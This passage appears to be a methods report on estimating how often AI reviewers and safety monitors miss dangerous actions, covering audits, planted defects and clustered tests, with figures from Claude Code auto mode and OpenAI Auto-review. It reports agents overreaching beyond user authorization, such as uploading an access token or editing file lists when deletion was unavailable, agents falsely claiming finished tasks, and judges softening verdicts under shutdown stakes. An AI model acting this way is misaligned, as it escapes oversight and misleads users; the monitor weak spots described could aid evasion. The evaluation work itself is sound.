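If they find one defective order, it stands for about 333 in the pile, and the estimated miss rate is 333 of 428, or 78%. If they find none, the estimate is zero. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples of this kind can give a misleading impression of perfect recall. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 3,000 only rules out a defect share above about 0.1%. In a pile of 998,000 that leaves room for about 996 hidden defects, and the upper bound on the miss rate is

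996 / (996 + 95) = 91%

The bank has found nothing wrong in 3,000 approvals, but it still can't rule out that its reviewer misses nine defective orders in ten. The audit is too small for such rare defects. Even without a reviewer, a random sample of 3,000 orders would include a defective one only about a quarter of the time.

To claim a miss rate of at most 5% for the year, the bank can afford five misses alongside the 95 catches, so the audit has to rule out six. If six defects are in the pile and the auditors check a share *f* of it, they find none of the six with probability (1 − *f*)⁶. This falls to 5% when *f* is 39%. For a 1% claim the audit has to rule out even a single miss, since one in 96 is already slightly more than 1%, and that takes 95% of the pile:

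| Claim for the year's orders | Hidden defects to rule out | Share of the pile to check | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at most 50% | 96 | 3% | 5,100 |
| At most 20% | 24 | 12% | 19,500 |
| At most 10% | 11 | 24% | 39,700 |
| At most 5% | 6 | 39% | 65,400 |
| At most 1% | 1 | 95% | 158,000 |

These figures assume that the auditors find no defects. Supporting the 5% claim would take nearly 40 people a full year, and a bank that could pay for the auditing needed to support the 1% claim would have little need for an AI reviewer.

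Small audits are much more useful where errors are common. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested an AI verifier that checks each claim in an AI-written medical answer against treatment guidelines. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims and flagged 606, of which 284 were wrong. A doctor then judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. These included all 11 that a second AI judge had disputed, and the doctor found three of them wrong. The second judge had accepted the other 89, and the doctor found two of those wrong. Disputed claims were heavily overrepresented in this sample, so Masimov and colleagues weighted the two groups by their true shares. They estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, compared with 5% from a simple count.

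Masimov and colleagues call this 3.2% a miss rate, but it is the share of accepted claims that were wrong. That is about 452 wrong claims accepted, compared with 284 caught, so the verifier missed about 61% of the errors. Their interval is compatible with anything from 25% to 77%. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) has a figure with the same limitation. People re-checked some answers that an AI judge had passed, which gave an upper bound of about 10% on the share of passed answers that were wrong, but the judge's miss rate could be far higher.

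### One year's orders or the reviewer's underlying rate

The audit figures in the table cover one year's orders. A bank can use them to find out how many bad payments it made that year. But to rely on the reviewer next year, it needs a bound on the *underlying* miss rate, the chance that the reviewer approves the next defective order.

The second bound is always looser. If auditors checked the entire pile and found no defective orders, the bank would know that the reviewer missed 0 of 95 defective orders that year. But those 95 are only a sample of the orders fraudsters might have sent, and catching all 95 bounds the underlying miss rate at 3.1%.

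A partial audit adds uncertainty about misses the auditors haven't found. Every defective order the bank knows of is either a catch or a miss that the auditors found. If all 95 are catches, found misses make up at most 3.1% of known defects in the long run, or 0.032 for each catch. Since the auditors find only a share *f* of the misses, the true ratio of misses to catches can be as high as 0.032/*f*. With 39% of the pile checked, the upper bound is 7.5% for the underlying rate and 5% for the batch. With 95% checked, the bounds are 3.3% for the underlying rate and 1% for the batch. More auditing within the year can't bring the bound on the underlying rate below 3.1%, because that would take more defective orders.

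### Checking where misses are more likely

A reviewer that scores each order for risk probably makes more mistakes near its cut-off than far below it, so auditors can check more orders near the cut-off and use weights to correct the resulting bias. Pinterest uses such weights to measure the misses of an AI reviewer that passes some images and sends the rest to people (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *PinSieve*). It records the probability *q* that each passed item would be selected for audit, and counts each bad item found in the audit as 1/*q* items. The miss rate is the weighted count of bad items among those the reviewer passed, divided by the weighted count of all bad items found. *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Li and Kanoulas, 2020) presents a version for document searches that gives an unbiased estimate of what remains, even though the sampling probabilities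 change as the search goes on.

Auditing more heavily where auditors expect misses helps if the misses are there. Suppose 48,000 of the bank's approvals scored near the cut-off and 950,000 scored far below it, and these approvals include five misses, four of them near the cut-off. A simple random audit of 3,000 approvals has a 1.5% chance of finding at least one miss. If auditors instead take 2,400 approvals from near the cut-off and 600 from the rest, the chance is 19%.

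The same change makes the upper bound much worse. If auditors find no defects in a sample of 600 from the 950,000 confident approvals, there could still be about 4,700 defects among those approvals, compared with up to 996 in the whole pile under the plain audit. The bank could ignore them only by assuming that the reviewer makes no confident mistakes, and the audit was supposed to test that assumption. If auditors find a confident miss, it counts as 1,583 misses and outweighs every other result. Gao and colleagues limit the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but counts such misses at less than their full weight.

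Confident mistakes are common enough to matter. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines AI agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. Flagging the 10% of runs that the best AI judge rated most suspicious caught 13% of these false claims, when random picking would catch 10%. A small statistical detector caught 72% at the same flag rate. A score from something other than an AI judge may therefore be a better guide for an audit, but the audit would still need random checks of cases the score doesn't flag. In Masimov and colleagues' audit, claims that the second judge disputed were wrong twelve times as often as the others, yet about two-thirds of the estimated misses were among claims that both models had accepted.

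### The elusion test

Lawyers have a standard procedure for auditing a pile that nobody has read. In American lawsuits each side must hand over its relevant documents, which may be a few thousand among millions. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, people read from the top, and at some point they stop. The *elusion test* estimates how many relevant documents they leave behind. Relativity's *Review validation statistics* defines the elusion rate as the "error rate of the discard pile". The steps below follow Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the guide to a widely used review program, with the bank's equivalents added:

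1. Fix the cut-off and freeze the model. The bank would freeze the reviewer's version and settings.
2. Define the discard pile, which consists of all documents below the cut-off that nobody has classified. For the bank, these are the approved orders.
3. Choose the confidence level and the sample size, and draw the sample at random.
4. Have a few knowledgeable people, typically fewer than ten, classify every item in the sample. A skipped item counts as relevant, so leaving out the hard ones can't improve the result.
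5. Divide the relevant items by the sample size to get the elusion rate, and multiply both ends of its confidence interval by the size of the pile.
6. Compare that range with the number of relevant items already found, which gives the miss rate.
7. Accept the result, or unfreeze the model and continue. The sampled documents then go into the model's training, so the next test needs a fresh sample.

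In an example from ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 from the discard pile, so the elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) is between 0.06% and 0.81%. The pile holds about 100,000 documents, so the search missed between 60 and 810 relevant ones. It had already found 4,000, so its miss rate is between 1% and 17%. A lawyer who quoted only the elusion rate of "under 1%" would make the search look much better than it was.

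The precision that vendors advertise can mislead in the same way. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that "±5% at 95% confidence" means only that someone sampled 385 documents at random. To estimate recall that precisely, the sample needs about 385 *relevant* documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calculates that this takes a sample of 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant. At the bank's prevalence, it would take 3.85 million orders, almost four years of traffic.

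The elusion test also can't detect mistakes by the people who read the documents above the cut-off. If they mark a relevant document as irrelevant, it never enters the discard pile. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs, gives a hypothetical case in which recall falls from 76% to 37% once auditors also sample the documents that people have read. The law firm Redgrave found a gap almost as large in a June 2026 comparison. The elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software calculated recall as 100%. An expert who didn't know the earlier verdicts judged a random sample of the whole collection and estimated recall at 64%. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in the same collection of 45,004. Forrest also reports that judges in two large American cases,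 over insulin prices and assaults on Uber passengers, refused to accept an elusion sample alone.

The bank's clerks released 1,905 of the 2,000 blocked orders as false alarms. If some of those were defective, the reviewer correctly blocked them but the bank still lost the money. An audit of the whole process should therefore sample the released orders as well as the approved ones. The bank could even recheck all 1,905 in about 320 hours.

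### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method, *capture–recapture*, can estimate how many defective orders exist without auditing the pile. The bank runs two reviewers on all orders, keeps each from seeing the other's verdicts, and has clerks check every order that either one blocks.

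Say reviewer A catches 80 defective orders and reviewer B catches 75, and 60 of these are the same orders. Reviewer A caught 60 of B's 75, or 80%. If A does equally well on the orders that B missed, its 80 catches are 80% of all defective orders, so there are 100. The general formula, named after Lincoln and Petersen, is

total = (A's catches × B's catches) / catches in common = 80 × 75 / 60 = 100

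Together the two reviewers caught 95 orders, which leaves an estimated five that neither caught. Reviewer A's miss rate comes out at 20%.

If there are also 20 clever forgeries that both reviewers approve, the three counts are still 80, 75 and 60, and the formula still gives 100. But there are now 120 defective orders, and A has missed a third of them. The bank can't detect this error from the counts. The estimate is too low when the reviewers tend to miss the same orders, and too high when they tend to catch different ones.

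Masimov and colleagues' data allow a rough check of how much this matters. The second judge confirmed 234 of the 284 errors the verifier had caught, and scaling up from the sample suggests it would have caught about 143 more. The formula then gives a total of 458 errors, of which about 30 escaped both models. The doctor's audit suggests that about 310 escaped both, though that figure is very uncertain because it rests on two wrong claims out of 89. A gap this large isn't surprising, because both models came from OpenAI and worked from the same instructions and guideline passages.

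Two AI reviewers are more likely to share weaknesses than to complement each other, so capture–recapture probably underestimates the miss rate. An estimate of 20% for reviewer A would therefore give the bank good reason to reject that reviewer, but an estimate of 1% would not justify certifying it.

### Waiting for harm to surface

Some misses come to light without an audit, such as when a supplier reports that a payment never arrived or an accountant finds an invoice for goods nobody ordered. If a share *s* of the misses has surfaced by the time the bank counts them, a year without any reports is as strong evidence of a low miss rate as a clean audit of that share of the pile, and it costs nothing.

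Reports take time to come in. Suppose 80% of misses eventually surface, after an exponentially distributed delay averaging six months. By the end of the year, only about 45% of that year's misses would have surfaced, since many of the orders are recent. If the reviewer had blocked 95 defective orders and no misses had been reported, the bank could rule out five or more misses, which gives an upper bound of 4% on the year's miss rate. Waiting another year would tighten the bound, but by then the bank might have replaced the reviewer.

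The result also depends heavily on the share of misses that ever surface. If that share is 20% instead of 80%, the same year without reports is consistent with up to 24 misses and a miss rate of up to 20%. The share differs by type of defect. A supplier whose payment went to the wrong account will complain within weeks, but a forged invoice for "consulting" may never be discovered. A forgery good enough to get past the reviewer may well get past the accountants too.

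Medicine has the same problem when doctors rely on follow-up to find out whether a patient with a clear result was healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a lung scan study in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, and the researchers relied on later signs of illness to reveal any disease in the other 74. Checking negative results less rigorously than positive ones makes a test look better than it is. A bank makes the same mistake if it investigates every blocked order but counts an approved order as sound because nobody has complained. To find out what share of misses leads to a complaint, the bank would need a set of misses found some other way, and an audit of 3,000 approvals will rarely find even one.

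## Testing with planted defects

A bank that can't find enough defective orders in its traffic can make some. A *planted defect* is a defective case that testers create or insert to see whether the reviewer blocks it. The testers know which orders they planted, so they don't have to search real traffic for defective orders or search approved orders for misses. However, the resulting bound applies only to planted orders, so the bank still has to show that real defective orders are no harder to catch.

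### Making the cases

Testers begin by listing the kinds of defect that would cause serious harm. For the bank, these might be forged invoices, altered account numbers and payments that employees arrange for themselves. Past incidents are a good source for this list. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's log of times its coding agents overreached, for example by uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. But a log contains only what somebody noticed, so testers also need help from people who know how fraudsters work.

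It helps to list causes as well as kinds of harm. SABER, a public test set for coding agents, does both. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 682 SABER tasks to compare systems that approve agents' commands. These tasks cover eight categories of harm and three causes: malicious instructions hidden in the agent's material, the agent's own mistakes, and explicit requests that are dangerous in the circumstances. Two of the 24 combinations contain only four tasks each. Even if a reviewer caught all four, the upper bound on its miss rate for that combination would be 53%.

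The testers then write each case from scratch or *mutate* a sound one, for instance by changing the account number on a real order. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) made 100 bugs by applying 13 kinds of change to eight code templates. Testers can also vary a situation systematically. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) created 128 prompts from four routine jobs, such as cancelling old computing tasks, by varying how vague the request was, how many targets it covered and how much was at risk.

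Each test case with a planted defect should have a twin that is identical except that it lacks the defect. Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which an agent runs a harmless-looking command, but the tool behind it deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task's twin has the same request and command but a harmless tool. Reviewers that read only the text blocked dangerous commands and their twins alike, so their catches didn't show that they could tell the two apart.

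*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the same problem with 12 AI models reviewing 114 pairs of hardware designs, one buggy and one correct. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs, fewer than most of the other models, but it also rejected 59% of the correct designs. Reading the reviewer's reasons also helps, because a reviewer can flag a buggy design without correctly explaining the bug. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%.

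### Hiding the cases and holding some back

Planted orders should reach the reviewer by the same route as ordinary ones and at a believable rate, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If the bank spreads 299 of them over a year, defective orders rise from 100 to 399 in a million, still only about one in 2,500. The bank also needs a safeguard after the reviewer to stop payment on any planted order the reviewer approves.

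Some of the cases must stay hidden from the developers. If they see 20 missed orders and add an instruction for each, the reviewer may catch all 20 next time without getting better at catching new ones. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested an Anthropic reviewer, it kept a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

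Dividing the cases between development and test sets by scenario is safer than dividing them one by one, because a developer who has seen one variant of a scenario partly knows the others. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents each operation in four contexts that differ in what the user has authorized. It uses 10 of its 50 scenarios for development and 40 for the test, and keeps all four variants of a scenario in the same set. It also keeps failed and missing answers in the denominator. The bank should do the same, counting a miss if its reviewer times out on a planted order and the order goes through.

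### Four miss rates for one reviewer

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its *auto mode*, an AI classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic has published its miss rate on three sets of dangerous actions, and researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich have published a fourth:

| Dangerous actions | Who ran the test | Number | Missed | Miss rate (two-sided 95% interval) |
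|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real overreaching actions | Anthropic | 52 | 9 | 17% (8% to 30%) |
| Synthetic data leaks | Anthropic | 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% (4% to 7%) |
| Planted dangerous commands | Anthropic, with a research vendor | 1,053 | 116 | 11% (9% to 13%) |
| Overreach on ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues | 142 | 115 | 81% (74% to 87%) |

The 52 real actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", may be too low. Anthropic's engineers tuned part of the classifier on these actions and used them to decide which parts of a session the classifier sees, so the actions were not a held-out set. The set also leaves out every dangerous action that nobody noticed.

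Anthropic generated the leaks, which include attempts to post sensitive data to a web address or push code to an untrusted server. On both sets, the classifier worked in two stages. The quick first stage missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and 1.8% of the leaks, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage rechecked the actions the first had blocked, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rates to the 17% and 5.7% in the table.

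A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a miss rate of 86%, while auto mode missed 116 of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake.

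If a person is to serve as a second check, it matters how much their misses overlap with auto mode's. Anthropic reports that testers blocked only six of the 116 commands auto mode missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it caught. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 9.5% of commands getting past both, but the actual share was 10.4%. The gap is small only because the testers caught so few commands.

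Ji and colleagues planted ambiguous situations and let the agent produce the actions itself. It attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let 115 of them through, including 51 that never reached the classifier because auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files directly. The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unauthorized actions it examined.

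### Why these results do not contradict each other

Chance can't explain a spread from 5.7% to 81%. A miss rate depends on both the reviewer and the mix of defects, and each of these tests used a different mix. Auto mode therefore has no single "real" miss rate, only a rate for a given mix.

Anthropic's account of its misses suggests why the mix matters so much. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Leaking data to an unknown server is wrong almost whatever the user said, so the classifier's weakness in judging consent rarely matters there. Ji and colleagues built all their tasks around this weakness, placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They say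 their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's.

The miss rate varied by task even within the test. Auto mode missed 93% of unauthorized actions when the agent was deleting stored files and 53% when it was cancelling jobs. File deletion accounted for 84 of the 142 unauthorized actions, so it has the most weight in the overall miss rate. If each of the four tasks had accounted for a quarter of the actions, the same rates would have given an overall miss rate of 75%.

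Other reviewers show the same pattern. Wu and colleagues ran six existing systems on two test sets and counted the tasks that ended in harm. On SABER the share was 15% to 21%. On their own tasks, where the harm is hidden inside a tool, it was 35% to 94%. (Their version of auto mode used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its results don't describe Anthropic's product.)

The tests also differ in what counts as part of the reviewer. The 70% describes Anthropic's classifier, and the 81% describes the protection auto mode users get. If the bank exempts orders under €100 from review, it has to count defective orders under €100 as misses or state that its bound doesn't cover them. Anthropic also kept changing auto mode between the first and last of these tests, so the four figures may not all describe the same version.

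### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

Auto-review, the OpenAI reviewer that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, has published results on three sets of dangerous actions:

| Test set | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overreach (data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations) | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Synthetic actions prompted by malicious instructions | 99.3% | 0.7% |
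| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

Trębacz and colleagues give no sample sizes, so a recall of 99.3% could mean one miss in 143 cases, which puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 3.3%, or seven misses in 1,000, which puts it at 1.3%.

The results also depend on which cases are included. Recall is 99.3% on three kinds of attack, but falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are added. OpenAI's team says that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. If so, some of the planted cases were not real defects. But a developer who decides this after seeing which cases its reviewer missed can explain away real misses too. The bank should have someone decide what counts as a serious defect before the reviewer sees any of the cases.

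Unlike the other two, MonitoringBench measures recall over whole sequences of actions, and it counts a sequence as caught if the reviewer would reject any one action in it. A reviewer that blocked 1% of actions at random would catch 18% of 20-action sequences, so this recall isn't comparable with the other two.

OpenAI uses synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few of the rare, dangerous situations. Counts of approvals and denials in ordinary traffic also aren't enough to determine the miss rate. In an illustration from the same team, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and never came up for review. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. Assuming all seven denials were correct, the miss rate is zero if the approvals include no harmful actions, 50% if they include seven, and 90% if they include 63.

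### Weighting by kind of defect

Testers can choose how many defects of each kind to plant, but they can't choose what fraudsters send. To get from one to the other, they measure the miss rate separately for each kind and weight it by that kind's share of real defects:

overall miss rate = Σ *w*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of real defects that are of kind *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the reviewer's miss rate on that kind. With Anthropic's miss rates of 17% for overreach and 5.7% for leaks, a company where nine in ten dangerous actions are overreach and the rest are leaks should expect an overall miss rate of about 16%. If the proportions were reversed, it should expect about 7%.

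The formula also shows what an untested kind costs. Suppose 60% of the bank's defective orders are forged invoices, 35% have altered account numbers, and 5% are payments that employees arrange for themselves. The testers plant thousands of the first two kinds and the reviewer catches them all, but nobody plants any employee payments. For all the test shows, the reviewer could miss every one of those, so the worst case is

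0.60 × 0% + 0.35 × 0% + 0.05 × 100% = 5%

The bank can't prove a miss rate below 5%, or five missed defects a year, no matter how many forged invoices it adds to the test. If the reviewer catches all 299 planted defects across the two tested kinds, the bound is about 6%. The bank can certify a 1% miss rate only if the untested kinds together make up less than 1% of defects.

Bounding the miss rate for the whole mix doesn't require many cases of a rare kind. If the bank plants 299 orders in the real proportions, about 15 of them employee payments, and the reviewer catches every one, the 1% bound holds for the whole mix. For employee payments alone, 15 catches with no misses only bound the miss rate at 18%, so the directors need a separate test if they care about employee fraud in particular.

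The shares are hard to estimate because the bank knows mainly about the defective orders its reviewer caught. Suppose the reviewer misses 1% of the two common kinds and 80% of employee payments. In a year with 95 defective orders of the common kinds and five defective employee payments, it catches about 94 and one. Employee payments then appear to be 1% of defects instead of 5%, and the formula gives an overall miss rate of 1.8% when the true rate is 5%. The bank can get a better estimate by dividing the number of catches of each kind by the catch rate measured on planted cases of that kind, so that one catch at a 20% catch rate counts as five defective orders.

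Kinds of defects missing from the list also go untested. If the last 299 confirmed defective orders all fit the list, unlisted kinds make up at most about 1% of the defects the bank finds, but they may make up more of those it doesn't find. Each kind's share of defects also changes over time. If employee payments grow from 5% to 20% of defective orders, the miss rate in this example rises from 5% to 17%, even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

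### Whether planted defects are easier to catch

Weighting corrects the mix of defect kinds, but a planted defect may still be easier to spot than a real one of the same kind. Mahmud offers the cleanest comparison, with real and planted bugs for the same 42 hardware designs. The planted bugs were single mutations, such as a swapped operator. Together, the 12 models missed real bugs in 28 of 504 checks (5.6%) and planted ones in nine of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud's explanation is that a mutation changes one visible detail, while most of the real bugs came from AI models and were in code written to look right.

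If the bank's planted orders were easier to the same degree, a 1% bound from them would mean a bound of about 3% for real orders. That factor of three could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 7.5 even if all 1,008 decisions were independent, which they were not, because every model reviewed the same designs.

Kumar and colleagues report a far larger gap. The best of five models scored 0.847 on their mutated code but 0.066 on 50 real bug fixes, measured by F1, which combines missed bugs and false alarms. Much of this gap probably comes from how they built the comparison. The real changes had a median length of 117 lines, against five for the mutations, and the researchers inferred where the real bugs were from the lines the fix changed. Four of the five models also found none of the planted performance bugs, such as database queries that fetch far too much.

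Using real cases instead of planted ones does not automatically solve the problem, because a test can include only cases that somebody has already found. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, tested OpenAI's code reviewer on bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the set could not include bugs that both had missed. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code, so it also matters who writes the planted cases. A reviewer may catch forgeries written by an AI model at a different rate from those written by a fraudster.

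A reviewer can look much worse when it is measured against human reviewers' comments. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of the same instruction files for coding agents, and found recall of 3.9% and 3.2% for two of the better AI reviewers. But some of the human comments were decisions about the project that a reviewer could hardly have guessed, such as which version of a programming language to support first.

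Planted defects can also be harder than real ones. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks is not the rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. A bound from cases that are harder than real ones is safe to rely on, though it may cause the bank to reject a good reviewer. But the bank can't know whether a planted set is harder or easier than real cases without comparing them. It can do this by rebuilding its known past frauds, planting them beside invented ones of the same kind, and comparing the miss rates. It can also ask an experienced clerk to sort a mixed pile into real and invented frauds. If the clerk does much better than chance, the invented frauds contain clues that the reviewer could also use.

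### Reviewers that recognize a test

A test can also go wrong if the reviewer treats planted orders differently because they look like a test. Suppose the reviewer misses 5% of real defective orders, but recognizes four-fifths of the planted ones by their made-up company names and blocks all of those. If it misses 5% of the remaining fifth, its measured miss rate will be 1%, and the bank will certify a reviewer that misses real defective orders at five times the measured rate.

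An AI model's verdicts may depend on the setting of the test. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,240 judgments from three AI judges, telling them in some cases that low scores would lead to the judged model being retrained or shut down. This made the judges more lenient. In the worst case, their detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%, which implies a fall from about 33% to 23%. When judges wrote out their reasoning, they never mentioned the consequences, so a tester would not have noticed the effect by reading it.

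This is indirect evidence for the bank's problem. Gupta and colleagues told the judges about the stakes, whereas a payment reviewer would have to infer that an order was a test. Their judges also became more lenient, which in a test would make the measured miss rate too high. The dangerous case is a reviewer that is stricter in tests than in real work, and their experiment doesn't show how common that is.

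The bank can test for this effect by submitting the same planted orders in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test and one with real company names, current dates and the usual attachments. If the reviewer misses more of the realistic orders, the bank should discard the result from the obvious ones. If it misses the same share of both, the obvious signs probably make little difference, but the reviewer may still be responding to a clue that both forms share.

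## Repeated cases, related cases and wrong labels

The 299 defective orders behind a 1% bound must each test the reviewer independently. Suppose the bank's testers have only 30 different forgeries and submit each one ten times. If the reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same forgery, the 300 clean results provide no more evidence than 30 would, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Submitting ten slight variations on each forgery may be little better.

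### Effective sample size

Statisticians call a group of related cases a *cluster*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual correction, which Leslie Kish described for surveys in 1965. It depends on the *intra-cluster correlation* ρ, the share of all variation in the results that comes from differences between clusters. If two cases in the same cluster are no more alike than any other two, ρ is 0. If they always have the same result, ρ is 1. With *k* cases in each cluster,

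design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

The *effective sample size* is the number of cases divided by the design effect, and it gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. For the bank's 300 orders and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, the effective sample size is about 55, and the upper bound is 5.3%. Even a weak correlation matters in large clusters. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

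The correlation is usually much stronger for repeated runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) reports a test in which seven AI models judged whether answers were correct, ten times per answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. By the same formula, no number of repeats would have been worth more than two independent judgments.

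Different questions can be almost as repetitive. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.9, so several thousand questions gave about as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model that gets 75% right, accounting for this raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

Testers who have 300 runs available should therefore run 300 different forgeries once each. They also have to say what they are counting. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial. Kaur also gives the example of the model Claude 2, whose developer reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts but had sampled five answers per prompt. About 1.2% of prompts produced at least one harmful answer, but readers can't calculate from those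 figures what share of all the answers were harmful.

### No success in 720 attempts

In July 2026 a company called Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude Code in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in the test. The upper bound on the success rate depends on how much the ten runs of a scenario have in common:

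| Assumption | Effective number of attempts | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 720 | 0.4% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| ρ = 0.93 | 77 | 3.8% |
| Only scenarios count | 72 | 4.1% |

Testers can't tell from the clean result which row is right, because they estimate ρ from variation in the results, and all 720 results are identical. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in the zero-miss formula is only a rough method, and prefers a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each scenario its own success rate. At a ρ of 0.5, that model lowers the bound from 2.3% to about 1.4%. The 4.1% bound is the safest because it holds for any ρ if the 72 scenarios are independent.

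These figures don't bound the reviewer's miss rate, because an attempt gives the reviewer a defective case only if the attack gets the agent to try something harmful. Without the reviewer or any other added safeguard, attacks on the same models succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, so a reviewer that approved everything would still have about an even chance of the same result, zero successes, against a given model. If the real reviewer faced two harmful actions and blocked both, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 78%.

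OpenAI's Codex did worse in the same evaluation, yet its result says more about its safeguards. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review switched on, which is 137 and 42 successes if each setting had 720 attempts. Auto-review and the sandbox together therefore let through roughly 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. (OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, according to Anthropic.)

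### Related cases with some misses

When a test includes misses, the tester can measure the effect of clusters directly. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave an AI auditor 110 defective programs, written for 56 programming problems. The auditor read each program eight times, and a single objection in any reading was enough to block it. It still missed 77 of them, or 70%:

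| Method | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|
| All 110 programs independent | 61% to 78% |
| Allowing for shared problems | 59% to 80% |

The first row is a standard calculation from the counts, and the second is Dong's interval, converted from recall to miss rate. Dong drew 56 problems at random with replacement, took all the programs for each, recalculated the rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. The wider interval corresponds to a design effect of about 1.5, which means the 110 programs give as much information as about 73 independent ones. The difference is modest because most problems contributed only two programs.

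This resampling method, called a *cluster bootstrap*, is a poor choice for a reviewer that rarely makes mistakes. In Dong's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only about 80% of the time when that rate was 3%. If the sample has no misses, no resample has any either, so the interval contains only zero. For a target near 1%, the bank should count each cluster as one case and use the exact bound.

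### When nobody knows how related the cases are

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let an assessor be unsure whether the tests are independent. Their model adds one number to the miss rate *m*, the chance λ that a miss is followed by another miss. The probability of *n* clean cases in a row is then

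(1 − *m*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*m*/(1 − *m*))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals *m*, the cases are independent and this is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If λ is 0.5, a reviewer with a 1% miss rate has a 22% chance of passing 299 cases without a miss, instead of 5%, and the bank needs 591 cases to bring that chance back down to 5%. If λ is 1, every case repeats the result of the first, so a reviewer with a 5% miss rate passes a test of any length 95% of the time.

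The assessor doesn't have to know λ. It is enough to state a prior for the miss rate and a probability that the results are positively correlated. Salako and Zhao derive the lowest confidence consistent with those two statements. Suppose the bank's prior has an average of about 1% and gives the reviewer a 63% chance of meeting the 1% target, and the bank has a 5% doubt about independence. Their formula gives:

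| Clean cases | Confidence in the 1% target, assuming independence | Lowest confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 79% |
| 200 | 95% | 83% |
| 299 | 98% | 82% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
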